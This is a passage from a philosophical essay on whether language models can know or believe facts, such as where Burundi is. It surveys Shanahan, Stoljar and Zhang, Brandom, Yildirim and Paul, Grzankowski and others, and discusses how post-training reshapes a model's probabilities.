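Shanahan describes a hierarchy of systems in which the word "belief" needs fewer caveats at higher levels. The bare model, at the bottom, does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. Because he connects belief with behaviour, he thinks it is misleading to speak of the bare model's beliefs, though reasonable to mention the knowledge it encodes.

A simple chatbot adds two loops to a language model, one for sampling a reply and one for taking turns with the user. The system now does things that people naturally describe in mental terms. Shanahan might tell a colleague that ChatGPT knows she is a computer scientist but thinks she wrote a paper he has never heard of. This is easier than talking about weights and strings, and it helps her make sense of the program's next replies. But even if the chatbot conversed as well as a person, Shanahan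 wouldn't say it had beliefs in the full sense.

Shanahan explains his reason with the example of a pot on the other side of a room. If someone asks whether the pot is full of water, a person can walk over, look inside and report back. If she thought it was full and finds it empty, she changes what she says and does. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" was originally used in situations like this. A chatbot that only handles text can't go and look.

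According to Shanahan's first paper, a system must be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence from the world before it can have *any* beliefs about the world, however it came by a particular one. This is a reply to the possible objection that Burundi isn't much like the pot, since Bob has probably never been there and learned where it is from an atlas or a teacher. Bob revises his beliefs about pots all the time, and he could do the same with Burundi if he had to.

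The reply leaves unclear how much of this ability is enough. A person who can't see or move can still find out about the pot by asking, and a user can also tell a chatbot that the pot is empty. Anita Avramides, an Oxford philosopher, raised the general difficulty at a colloquium with Shanahan in October 2024. According to Storrs-Fox in *Write Up*, she said we need to know more precisely what these systems lack before we can judge whether one could ever have it.

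The next level is image input, which Shanahan was wary of in the first paper because most systems at the time had only learned which words and pictures tend to go together. Such a system may label a photograph "dog" because it shows a kennel. He thought talk of belief would be less problematic if a system formed hypotheses about an image, checked them, perhaps by asking a person, and was then trained further not to make false statements.

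Language models can also use tools, for example to retrieve web pages or run code. Shanahan had already imagined a system that regularly consulted Wikipedia and edited its language model to keep the predictions accurate. He granted that the intentional stance becomes more compelling for such a system. But he said that when Alice looks up Burundi, more changes in her than a model of which words follow which.

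Systems with a real or simulated body are at the top. Shanahan's example was SayCan, a robot system from 2022. When a user asked the robot to clear up a spill, a language model scored simple actions, such as finding a sponge, by how useful they would be. A separate module used the robot's sensors to estimate which actions were possible at that moment, and the robot took the action with the best combined score. If such a robot says it can fetch a cup and then does so, a user might say it knew there was a cup. Shanahan thought an engineer might hesitate to say it understood the situation, especially if it could only do a handful of things in a carefully controlled room. Its language model had also learned only from text, not by talking to people while doing things with them.

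### What his later work changes

Shanahan (2025) says little about belief in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, which is about consciousness and selfhood. He deliberately leaves out tools, images and memory between conversations. He says more about how a community should decide which words to apply to unfamiliar things. He hopes for an informed consensus that comes out of a society-wide conversation and draws on both people's experience of these systems and scientific work on their mechanisms.

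He advises against giving central philosophical words radically new uses, but then argues the other side. People in every culture have talked about ghosts, angels and gods, so applying the language of consciousness to something without a body may not be so far from its ordinary use. He concludes that there are no ultimately right answers about the selfhood of such systems. He was already moving in this direction in the first paper, where he suggested that words like "believes" might shift in meaning, or new words appear, once people had lived with these systems for long enough.

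In *Large Language Models*, an undated overview of his work, Shanahan suggests another way of talking, in which a chatbot plays the role of a human character, or of many characters at once. On this view, BOT plays someone who knows where Burundi is. Storrs-Fox reports that Rahul Santhanam, a computer scientist at the Oxford colloquium, doubted that this avoids the problem. Santhanam pointed out that playing a role may itself require beliefs and intentions. He also asked what separates playing at something from actually doing it, since chess computers really do play chess.

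Shanahan discussed the word "belief" again in a talk at University College London in May 2026. ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026), on a cryptocurrency news site, translates his remarks roughly and sometimes garbles them, so his exact words are uncertain. He appears to have said that he is less resistant to using the word for today's language models, and feels less need to qualify it, because systems that can search and act are more answerable to the outside world. He also said that the principles governing such words change with people's way of life.

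Shanahan found it tempting to say that a chatbot knows things, but he held back from saying so of a basic text-only system. It is tempting because he can have a long, detailed conversation with a chatbot about boilers and the pipes in his own house. Nobody can discuss car parks with a satnav, even though his wife may say that it thinks they are still in the car park.

He also discussed research by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, on how a model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit. According to ChainCatcher, he concluded that the model does understand addition, in a very peculiar way. The words he is willing to use about a system can therefore depend on how it works internally.

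### Whether "category mistake" still fits

A philosopher who only discusses the use of words can still accuse someone of a category mistake, since Ryle's test was about which sentences make sense. But Shanahan can no longer suggest that the mistake is permanent. If the right use of "know" depends on how people use the word, and this changes, a sentence that is a category mistake today may be good English in twenty years.

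The term is also hard to reconcile with a hierarchy. "Saturday is in bed" doesn't become more sensible if Saturday is improved, whereas Shanahan thinks "belief" fits better at each higher level. He could say that the category boundary lies just above the bare model, between a thing that does nothing and a thing that behaves, and that the differences of degree begin after that. Only a pair of loops separates the bare model from a simple chatbot, and the loops contain no information about Burundi. Perhaps adding them can still turn nonsense into sense, because a simple program that carries out a chess strategy can attack a queen, while the same strategy written in a notebook can't.

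By 2024 Shanahan was putting the point more gently. He wrote that using "belief" for a passive model takes the word too far from its original home "for comfort", which is a weaker objection than calling that use senseless. He also described the bare model as "hardly an interesting case".

The distinction between knowing a word pattern and knowing a fact about Africa holds up better. People check which word is likely by looking at texts, and they check where Burundi is by looking at maps or at the land itself. Anyone who confuses the two will look for evidence in the wrong place. Confusing them would be a mistake even if everyone said that chatbots know things, because we could still ask which of the two a chatbot knew, just as we can ask about Bob.

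### Who decides where a word belongs

Ordinary usage is already changing. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) describes a "striking increase" in how readily the public and users attribute minds to AI systems. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats such everyday practice as a reason to credit language models with knowledge and beliefs, understood in a metaphysically undemanding way, though further evidence could defeat that reason. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) says "What counts is use!" and asks whether ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are all so credulous that they can't tell competent language from parroting. Its argument is about using language rather than knowing facts, but it appeals to use, as Shanahan does, and reaches a conclusion far more favourable to the models.

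Shanahan quotes Wittgenstein's remark that philosophy "may in no way interfere with the actual use of language". This raises the question of what entitles a philosopher to tell ordinary speakers to be careful when they say that ChatGPT knows where Burundi is.

Specialists don't have an agreed usage of their own. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) describes a talk on medical decisions by language models in which an audience member objected as soon as the speaker said "beliefs". The speaker replied that it isn't clear exactly what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

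On a stricter reading of Wittgenstein, whether a model knows something would not depend on changing fashions in how people use the word. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, holds that making a claim requires a position in a practice where others can challenge the speaker, demand reasons and hold her responsible. He argues that only the human side has such a position in conversations with language models, so crediting the model with human standing is a category mistake however capable it becomes. This view preserves the full meaning of "know" but makes everything the model does irrelevant. Fenoglio accepts that consequence deliberately, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the required position. Shanahan can't adopt this view, because what a system can do matters a great deal in his hierarchy.

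Another objection is that some questions aren't for speakers to settle. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth cites Shanahan and says that social or linguistic consensus doesn't determine whether something is conscious. The objection is less troubling for knowledge. Someone who accepted every fact about what BOT does and how it does it, but still asked whether it *knew*, might be repeating the mistake of Ryle's visitor to Oxford.

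Shanahan's best answer is in his old footnote about "really". He can say that the proper judges are speakers who have learned how a system works and where it fails, whatever most people currently say. Saying that someone knows something creates expectations. If Bob knows where Burundi is, Alice expects him to give the same answer tomorrow, to recognise the fact in other words, and to reconsider if a good map contradicts him. If he did none of this, she would stop saying that he knew. People already take back the word "know" in this way when they have used it of a satnav and someone asks whether it has any idea what a car park is.

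Shanahan can therefore ask people to learn the relevant facts about the chatbot and then apply the standard they already use for one another, rather than impose a new one. This would also explain why his position seems to have softened by 2026, since the systems had changed and an informed speaker would have less to retract. But his "no" about BOT was then a judgement on one simple kind of program, and we can't extend it to other systems without examining them.

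Even informed speakers would have to decide how strictly to use the word "know". Bob is often wrong about geography, but nobody concludes that he has no beliefs about it. According to Storrs-Fox, Avramides warned against selling "our words cheap" to systems that are merely "good enough". Santhanam was more generous, suggesting that if a chess computer can know the best move, a language model may really know things too.

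## The view that language models know nothing about the world

Some philosophers go much further than advising caution about the word "know". Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think* that ChatGPT has no thoughts. If they are right, it has no beliefs either, so on the usual view that knowledge requires belief, it can't know where Burundi is or anything else about the world.

### The argument from rationality

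Their argument is short:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows, since nothing can be both rational and not rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out the argument in detail in *How LLMs Might Think* before criticising it. In Stoljar and Zhang's sense, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail the conclusion or at least confirm it, as wet streets confirm that it rained. People meet this undemanding standard despite the many reasoning errors that psychologists have catalogued.

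Stoljar and Zhang think ChatGPT would fall below even this bar, because any beliefs it could reason from would be about the statistics of words. In the case of Burundi, the inference would look like this:

- Starting belief: "Burundi" is the likeliest word after "The country to the south of Rwanda is".
- Conclusion: Burundi is south of Rwanda.

According to Stoljar and Zhang, the starting belief doesn't support the conclusion, because the belief is about a word and the conclusion is about a country. ChatGPT would make the same mistake about Paris, the Moon and everything else it discussed, so it would be irrational nearly all the time.

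Perhaps ChatGPT's conclusions are about words too, for example that "Burundi" is the right word to print next, in which case the inference is good. Stoljar and Zhang think this helps little, because ChatGPT would be reasoning correctly only about tokens. But it leaves a gap in their argument, because a system that reasons well about tokens is a rational thinker, so we could no longer conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think. We could conclude only that it has no thoughts about Africa, which is still enough for the view that it knows nothing about the world.

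This is a better argument than the nursery rhyme. It uses a complete sentence about geography, and it objects to bad evidence, not grammar. It also supplies a step that the rhyme lacked. Stoljar and Zhang start from the difference between facts about words and facts about countries. They add that ChatGPT would have only facts about words to go on and that thinkers are mostly rational, and they conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think.

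### Could a thinker be irrational all the time?

Stoljar and Zhang claim only that thinkers are by and large rational, not that they are rational by definition. They ask us to imagine an individual that never responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to assume that this individual isn't a thinker than that it is an extremely irrational one.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a system that kept confusing words with countries would still be thinking. A maths teacher who finds a wrong step in a pupil's work concludes that the pupil made a bad inference. A bad inference is still an inference, and inferring is a kind of thinking.

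Gottlieb and colleagues check whether a bad inference still counts as an inference under three quite different theories. Paul Boghossian holds that to infer something is to take one's starting beliefs to support it. People can do that wrongly and still be inferring, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees it. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that the mind has built-in rules for moving from thoughts of one form to thoughts of another. Such a rule could be a bad one that led, for example, from "If it's Burundi, it borders Tanzania" and "It borders Tanzania" to "It's Burundi". Cameron Buckner thinks inference can be as simple as judging that the present case resembles earlier ones. His example is lions that have learned to attack giraffes stuck in a sandy riverbed. Gottlieb and colleagues add that a lioness who misjudges the depth of the sand and gets kicked in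 the head has still made an inference, though a bad one.

This reply is convincing about inference, but it doesn't refute Stoljar and Zhang. "Whatever is irrational thinks" and "whatever thinks is rational" can both be true, provided that nothing is irrational all the time. Stoljar and Zhang can agree that ChatGPT would be thinking if it made these terrible inferences, but deny that it makes any. The reply does show how much of their case depends on a judgement about one imagined individual.

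Stoljar and Zhang could find more support in Donald Davidson's argument that we can interpret someone as having beliefs only if we find most of what he believes reasonable. But this principle causes trouble for the rest of their argument. An interpreter who wanted ChatGPT's answers about Burundi to make sense would credit it with beliefs about Rwanda and its neighbours, which fit those answers much better than beliefs about token statistics do. Stoljar and Zhang instead choose its starting beliefs by looking at how the system works, and then object that these beliefs don't support its answers. If they rely on Davidson to show that thinkers are rational, they need to explain why his principle doesn't also apply to the choice of starting beliefs.

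Simon Goldstein also argues from the design of language models to their irrationality. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, he argues that if someone asks a next-word predictor for probabilities about the world, the answers are bound to be incoherent. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.9 to Burundi's being south of Rwanda and 0.2 to its not being so. If it bets accordingly, it will pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the system loses ten cents either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. But ideal rationality is a far higher standard than Stoljar and Zhang's, and people don't meet it either. A bettor with incoherent probabilities may still know where Burundi is.

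### Beliefs about probabilities, or a skill with words

Stoljar and Zhang's argument also assumes that if a model thinks, it has beliefs about how likely words are. In the invented example from earlier, the network gives "Burundi" a probability of 0.86, but it doesn't follow that the network believes "Burundi" has that probability.

Fluent English speakers know how to order adjectives. They say "a little red book", not "a red little book", though few could state the rule and many have never noticed that there is one. A model's ability to predict the next word may be the same kind of know-how. Intellectualists hold that know-how is itself knowledge of some truth, but they would still have to show that a model has know-how and that the truth in question is about probabilities.

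It is also hard to treat the probabilities as something the model reasons from, because the network computes them last. If the network makes any inference on the way to "Burundi", it must start from something earlier in the computation, and one can't tell from the final probabilities what those earlier stages represent. Post-training makes the assumption even harder to defend, because afterwards the probabilities no longer estimate how often one word follows others in any body of text, so many of them would be false if they were beliefs about word frequencies.

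The word "belief" may be part of the trouble. In the seminar that Jessica describes, the speaker replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", and a listener objects that "subjective" implies a person who experiences something. Another listener then asks whether "beliefs" just means a probability distribution, as in decision theory. In that sense a bare model might have a belief, with 86 per cent confidence, that the next word is "Burundi". That belief would be about the next word, not about a probability, just as someone who is fairly sure that it will rain has a view about the weather and needn't have one about her own confidence.

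Stoljar and Zhang could restate their argument in terms of such confidence, which would still be about words rather than countries. But then it is hard to find the bad inference. The model is confident of a word and the program prints it, and nothing in this requires inferring anything about Africa from the word. A sceptic can still say that the model is skilled with words but knows no facts. This simpler denial needs its own defence, because the charge of irrationality no longer supports it.

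### What people write as evidence

If a model does have beliefs about which words people use, Stoljar and Zhang hold that those beliefs don't even confirm anything about the world. This claim seems too strong, as the example of Alice and her dozen encyclopedias suggests.

Imagine that Alice knows Rwanda's four neighbours are Uganda, Tanzania, Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but has no idea which of them lies to the south. She gives Burundi a probability of 0.25. She then learns that "Burundi" is the commonest word after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Say there was a 0.95 chance of this if Burundi really is the southern neighbour, and a 0.02 chance if it isn't. Writing $H$ for the claim that Burundi is south of Rwanda and $E$ for the fact about words, Bayes' theorem gives

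$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.25}{0.95 \times 0.25 + 0.02 \times 0.75} \approx 0.94$$

The fact about words raises the probability of the fact about the country from 0.25 to 0.94, so the first fact confirms the second by any ordinary standard.

The calculation depends on the figure of 0.02, which reflects Alice's assumption that writers rarely get this kind of thing wrong. For the ten-per-cent myth about brains, the figure would be high, because people would often write the sentence whether or not it was true. So someone who has some idea of when writers are reliable can use what they write as evidence about the world.

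Stoljar and Zhang have a good reply, which is that the reliability of writers is a fact about people, so a model whose beliefs are all about tokens couldn't have a belief about it. Whether it would need one depends on an old dispute about testimony, the philosophers' term for learning something by being told. David Hume thought that we should trust what people tell us only because experience has shown that they are usually right. Thomas Reid thought that we may believe what we are told unless we have reason to doubt it. If Reid was right, a child can learn where Burundi is from her teacher without forming a view about the reliability of teachers.

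Even on Reid's view, the child has to understand what the teacher says. The statistician had plenty of data about strings, but she couldn't read the language in her frequency tables, so nobody had told her anything. The argument from rationality therefore seems to need the further claim that a model doesn't understand the text it learned from. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defend that claim with a story about an octopus that learns the patterns in messages on an undersea cable, and *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further, arguing that what a model produces has no meaning. Stoljar and Zhang present their argument as an alternative to Bender and Koller's, but it may depend on Bender and Koller's argument.

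The claim that all of a model's beliefs would be about tokens also needs defending. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, complain that sceptics often move from a true description, such as "ChatGPT predicts text", to "ChatGPT *just* predicts text". They point out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen, and that nobody would conclude that it is worthless. Saying "all" can involve the same mistake as saying "just". The fact that a model handles tokens is a reason to suspect that its beliefs, if it has any, are about tokens, but it doesn't show that all of them are. A historian who has spent her life working with documents still has beliefs about wars. Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT has evidence that justifies its beliefs.

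### Association without reasoning

Gottlieb and colleagues think that if a language model thinks at all, it probably does so only by association. Association is moving from the thought of Paris to the thought of France because the two have so often gone together. In inference, a person moves from one thought to another because the first supports the second, as from "It rained last night" to "The ground is wet."

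One way to tell an association from an inference is to look at what can change it. Suppose a man vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic dish of dried fish soaked in lye, and afterwards feels sick at the smell of it. Explaining that someone had poisoned that particular fish won't help him. He could get over it by smelling lutefisk many times without falling ill, which psychologists call extinction, or by coming to connect it with something pleasant, which they call counterconditioning. But a good reason can change an inference, so if only extinction and counterconditioning affect a mental transition, it is probably an association.

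Gottlieb and colleagues then describe ways to change what a language model does. More training on text works like extinction. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would follow "sleep" with "furiously", but after enough training on Wikipedia it might write "peacefully". Post-training works like counterconditioning. If raters mark down "that's a stupid question", the model will stop producing it. Changing the sampling settings affects the output as a whole. They compare this to putting electrodes in someone's brain, which would disturb both associations and inferences.

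Ordinary conversation is the hard case for this view. If Alice tells a chatbot that Baltimore isn't in Texas, it will probably stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas, and that looks very much like responding to a reason. The view's defenders also grant that when a model reads "1 gives 3, 2 gives 5, 3 gives 7" and works out that 4 gives 9, this doesn't look much like association. They reply that the network's parameters, where they take a model's lasting beliefs to be stored if it has any, stay fixed during a conversation. They conclude that the chatbot can't come to believe what Alice tells it, and so can't act on it as a reason, because acting on a reason requires believing it.

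This is the weakest step in the argument. Some people with severe amnesia can't form new long-term memories, yet they can follow a conversation and change their minds when someone corrects them. A man with this condition plainly responds to Alice's remark as a reason, even if he forgets it ten minutes later. The text of the conversation, which the network processes again for every new token, could play the part of short-term memory for a chatbot. Gottlieb and colleagues would need to explain why only what is in the parameters counts.

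If Gottlieb and colleagues are right anyway, a model would get from "south of Rwanda" to "Burundi" without having any reason for its answer. Philosophers who think that a knower must be able to call evidence to mind would then deny that the model knows the answer. Reliabilists might not deny this, provided the model had a belief, but Gottlieb and colleagues leave open whether it does.

### Brandom's parrot

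In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), the American philosopher Robert Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as any person, but Brandom denies that it believes or knows that anything is red. He compares its response to the way iron reliably rusts when it gets wet.

According to Brandom, the parrot doesn't grasp what follows from what it says. A person who calls something red can tell that it is therefore coloured, that it isn't green, and that its being scarlet would be a reason to call it red. Having the concept means being able to make such inferences. Brandom adds that someone who makes a claim takes on a commitment. Other people may ask what entitles her to it and hold her to its consequences. So he thinks reliable responses aren't enough for knowledge, and that the knower must also take part in the practice of giving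 and asking for reasons.

A language model trained on text is nearly the reverse of Brandom's parrot, although critics often call such models "stochastic parrots". The model has never encountered anything red, but it is good at the inferences that the parrot can't make. Given that a ball is scarlet, it will output that the ball is red, coloured and not green. Someone who wants to use the parrot against language models has to identify something other than inference that they lack.

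One possibility is that the model only associates "scarlet" with "red", as Gottlieb and colleagues suspect. It would then be a parrot with an enormous repertoire that responds to words instead of colours. Another is that the model says the right things but commits itself to nothing, because no one can hold it responsible. Fenoglio's view of conversation with machines is close to this. Experiments could count against the first objection, but better performance alone would never answer the second, because it would not make the model someone who owes others a reason.

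### "Instrumental knowledge"

The psychologist Yildirim and the philosopher Paul, both at Yale, look for a middle position in *From task structures to world models* (2023; published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2024). They grant language models what they call instrumental knowledge, which they define as knowledge of true propositions that a system has in virtue of its abilities, above all the ability to work out from a prompt what sort of task it poses. This is not quite Ryle's knowing-how, because what the system knows is still a proposition.

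Ordinary human knowledge of the world, which they call worldly knowledge, also requires the knower to grasp the proposition by using a world model. This is an inner representation that preserves the structure of real things and their causes. A person who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball can picture how each arrangement would behave. Someone with worldly knowledge of Burundi would presumably rely on something like a map.

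Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the question about balancing ten times, and it answered correctly every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead of a ball and a box, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. They suggest that it may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works well for common phrases and less well for rare ones. But this is one pair of questions to one model, and we can infer little from it about later models.

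They see the boundary as a matter of degree. A detailed world model takes a lot of resources, and a rough one is enough for most tasks, so training may give a network only as much knowledge of the world as its usual tasks require. They think predicting text could lead a network to recover some of the structure of the world that produced the text, though they admit that believing this in 2023 took "a leap of faith".

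Goddu, Noë and Thompson replied in the same journal, in *LLMs don't know anything*, that it takes three such leaps, all of them into absurdity. They start from the fact that a language model is a model, and so a tool. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and the abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. In their view, the people who make and use these tools have the knowledge.

Goddu and colleagues also object to the term "instrumental knowledge". In research on learning, it refers to what a person or animal finds out by acting and seeing what happens, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food. They contrast this with watching lights on a wall repeatedly go green, yellow, red. Anyone can predict that green comes after red without knowing that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or what would change the sequence. Goddu and colleagues hold that no amount of prediction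 from observation can teach what it is to make something happen, which people learn by acting in pursuit of their own needs. They conclude that knowledge requires an agent, and that language models, which perform only our tasks and never their own, can neither do nor know anything.

Yildirim and Paul think that knowledge of the world requires the right kind of inner representation, which a network might come to have. Goddu and colleagues think that it requires a life in which one acts, so even a perfect map of Africa inside a network would not persuade them that the network knows about the world.

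The comparison with the map is weaker than it sounds, because a hired guide also serves the traveller's purposes, and he does know the way home. Goddu and colleagues would answer that the guide has purposes of his own. But then their argument depends on agency, and the fact that people use language models as tools adds nothing to it.

The traffic light example supports a good point about causes. But Burundi's location isn't a fact about causes, and Alice didn't learn it by intervening on anything. Astronomers also learn about distant stars without intervening on them. Goddu and colleagues could say that people can know such things only because they have learned about causes elsewhere, much as Shanahan says that Bob can have beliefs about Burundi because he can revise his beliefs about pots. That may be so, but it needs an argument, and their two-page letter gives one only for the understanding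 of causes.

They also mean their denial to apply to every language model, however good. Many philosophers who doubt that models know anything don't make such a broad claim. *Defining Knowledge (2024)* describes a survey in which 54 per cent of the philosophers said that language models didn't know anything in practice at that time, and 11 per cent said that they did. Only 33 per cent said that such models couldn't know things even in theory, and 24 per cent said that they could. The computer scientists were almost evenly split over the models of the day, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent yes, but 55 per cent thought that a language model could have knowledge in theory.

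## The view that a system can know facts by predicting words

The computer scientists who thought that a language model could in theory have knowledge didn't have to deny that it predicts words. "She is pressing a button" and "She is ringing the doorbell" can both be true of the same finger movement. Several philosophers think that "It predicts the next word" and "It knows where Burundi is" could likewise both be true of the same program.

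### Two descriptions of one process

The neuroscientist David Marr held that we fully understand an information-processing system only when we can describe it at three levels. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, apply his scheme to language models. A pocket calculator is a simpler example:

- At the computational level, we say what problem it solves and why. It multiplies.
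- At the algorithmic level, we describe its procedure. It might work out seven eights by repeated addition, or look up the answer in a table.
- At the implementational level, we describe the chips and wires.

Predicting the next word is the problem the network solves, which places it at the computational level. It doesn't specify how the network solves that problem. The network might reach "Burundi" by recalling a sentence, or by using something more like a map. Keller and Eisenmann point out that engineers know the hardware, the sequence of matrix multiplications and the training objective, but can't tell from these what a trained model will be able to do.

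In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) define the Redescription Fallacy as arguing that a system can't have some mental capacity simply because its workings can be described in plainer, less abstract terms. For example, it would be wrong to conclude that a piano can't produce harmony just because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think just because it is a collection of firing neurons.

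Such arguments also need evidence that a system of that description can't do the thing in question. Sometimes there is such evidence. For example, a piano can't make a held note swell, because a struck string starts to fade almost at once. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, mention proofs that the usual kind of network can't solve certain computational problems unless engineers change its design. Someone who wants to show that a predictor of words can't know any geography would need comparable evidence.

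According to the 2026 article, the fallacy rests on two mistakes: ignoring post-training, which optimises a chatbot for more than prediction, and treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what it does. Shanahan once said that predicting sequences is all a bare model does, a remark he later regretted. If we read the remark as a proof that the model knows nothing, it seems to involve the second mistake.

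### Wallpaper cleaner and genes

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote Shanahan's remark that next-token prediction is what a language model does as "an engineering fact". They ask why the description should stop there. A more hard-nosed critic could say that a model only crunches numbers. They reject this because training rewards the network for predicting words, so the purpose of the number crunching is prediction. They then apply the same reasoning to the level above prediction.

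Grzankowski and colleagues think that a thing gains a new function when people use it in a new way and it is developed further for that use, but not through use alone. Play-Doh first went on sale as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy because children began to play with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds and developed it for play. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company has reformulated it for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is still just a water displacer. They think a chatbot is more like Play-Doh, because post-training develops the network further by adjusting it to answer questions and give advice.

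This is a good argument against the word "just", but it doesn't show that the system knows anything. An atlas is also designed to answer questions about where countries are, and it doesn't know anything. The argument also doesn't apply to the bare model, which has had no post-training. And if Schüle is right that post-training mostly adjusts the output, a network could change from a predictor into a question-answerer without learning any geography.

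Their other argument is that predicting the next word can't explain why a system is good at some things and bad at others, because systems with different strengths all do it. A system that answers questions about baseball might be good on the pitchers of the 1970s and bad at telling someone how to whisk an egg, but it predicts the next word just as a system that gives baking advice does.

Grzankowski and colleagues compare "just next-token prediction" to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams proposed in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularised. On that view, natural selection works only on genes. Grzankowski and colleagues object that this hides what happens in the genome as a whole. "Selfish" genetic elements spread by making as many copies of themselves as possible, which can disrupt the genome's ability to make and regulate proteins. To understand the conflict, a biologist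 has to look at selection on both the element and the whole genome. Similarly, a language model assembles its text one token at a time, but it can write a sensible paragraph only because it has learned how tokens relate over long stretches.

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this. The baseball system learned from text about baseball, which explains its strengths without appealing to knowledge. At the higher level, Grzankowski and colleagues find a network of associations among tokens, which they say only "possibly" includes semantic structure. That is compatible with Stoljar and Zhang's view that a model could at best have beliefs about tokens. The description "It predicts the next word" leaves out a lot, but the argument doesn't establish that this includes knowledge of facts about Africa.

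### When one explanation replaces another

Grzankowski also co-wrote *Deflating Deflationism*, which sets out what a sceptic would have to show. Suppose the sceptic says that we don't need to mention knowledge to explain why ChatGPT printed "Burundi", because prediction explains it already. This works only if two conditions hold:

1. **Competition:** accepting the explanation by prediction requires us to reject the explanation by knowledge.
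2. **Better Explanation:** the explanation by prediction is the better one, for example because it assumes less.

Competition faces a problem because Bob's answer can also be explained without mentioning knowledge, in terms of nerve cells and muscles. Most people don't think this shows that he didn't know the answer. A sceptic must therefore either deny that Bob knew, on the same grounds, or explain why the two kinds of explanation compete in a model but not in Bob.

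Predicting text also involves many different tasks. Continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can be a logic problem, and continuing the sentence about Rwanda can be a geography problem. Training a network on prediction doesn't prevent it from learning logic or geography, though it may fail to learn them from such examples.

The explanations do sometimes compete. If a chatbot reports a conscious experience, we can explain the report by its training text, which is full of people describing their experiences, without supposing that the chatbot had one. Finding the source of an answer in a text doesn't count against knowledge in the same way, though a sceptic might argue that it does for a chatbot's answers about Burundi, since the training text is also full of geography. Reading about toothaches doesn't give anyone a toothache, but people often learn where countries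 are by reading.

As for Better Explanation, assuming less is an advantage only when two explanations are otherwise equally good. "It predicted the next token" would have explained "Tanzania" just as well as "Burundi", so we can't use it to predict what the program will do next. "It knew the answer" is riskier because it leads us to expect that the program will also name Burundi when asked which country a traveller enters on the way south, which we can check.

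The sceptic may reply that she also makes a prediction, that the program will go wrong when the wording changes. *Deflating Deflationism* answers that this prediction comes from a different hypothesis, that the program matches superficial patterns. A network trained to predict words might do that, or it might do something more general. This answer seems right, but it gives the sceptic a better argument than her original one. Superficial matching does compete with knowledge as an explanation, and it would be the better explanation if the program did go wrong where she expects.

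### How much post-training changes

Shanahan responds to the argument from post-training by saying that post-training still produces a model of how words are distributed in human text, only slightly skewed.

In a common form of post-training, people rank several replies to the same prompt. A second network learns from these rankings to give any reply a score, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. There is usually a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the training worked perfectly, the new probabilities would be

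$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} P_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a whole reply, $r$ its score, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. "Skewed" is therefore a fair description, because the new probabilities are the old ones multiplied by a factor and rescaled so that they add up to one.

The skew can still be large on prompts where it matters. Suppose someone asks how much of their brains people use, and a bare model gives a probability of 0.6 to replies that repeat the ten-per-cent myth, 0.2 to replies that correct it and 0.2 to the rest. If the correct replies score $3\beta$ higher than the others, their factor is about 20 times as large. After rescaling, the correct replies have a probability of about 0.83 and those that repeat the myth have about 0.12. The model might hardly change on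 most other prompts and still go from usually repeating the myth to usually correcting it.

Which replies the raters score highly matters more than the size of the skew. If the raters check facts, post-training favours true replies, but if they believe the myth, it may make the myth more likely. Millière and Buckner's 2026 article describes how Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière build on this point. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can select states inside a network because those states contribute to accurate replies, and that this can give the states the function of carrying information about the world. If so, even a slight skew could make an important difference.

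Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against thinking of post-training as a filter on top of an unchanged model. Post-training alters the same parameters that encode what the model learned earlier. This doesn't refute Shanahan, who could reply that most of what those parameters encode still comes from predicting text, and that a model of what careful people would write is still a model of words. But to predict what a careful writer would say about Burundi in a sentence nobody has written yet, a network may need to contain some of the facts the writer would rely on.

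### Block's machine

The arguments so far remove reasons for denying that a model could know things, but they don't show that it knows anything. A machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981 helps to explain why.

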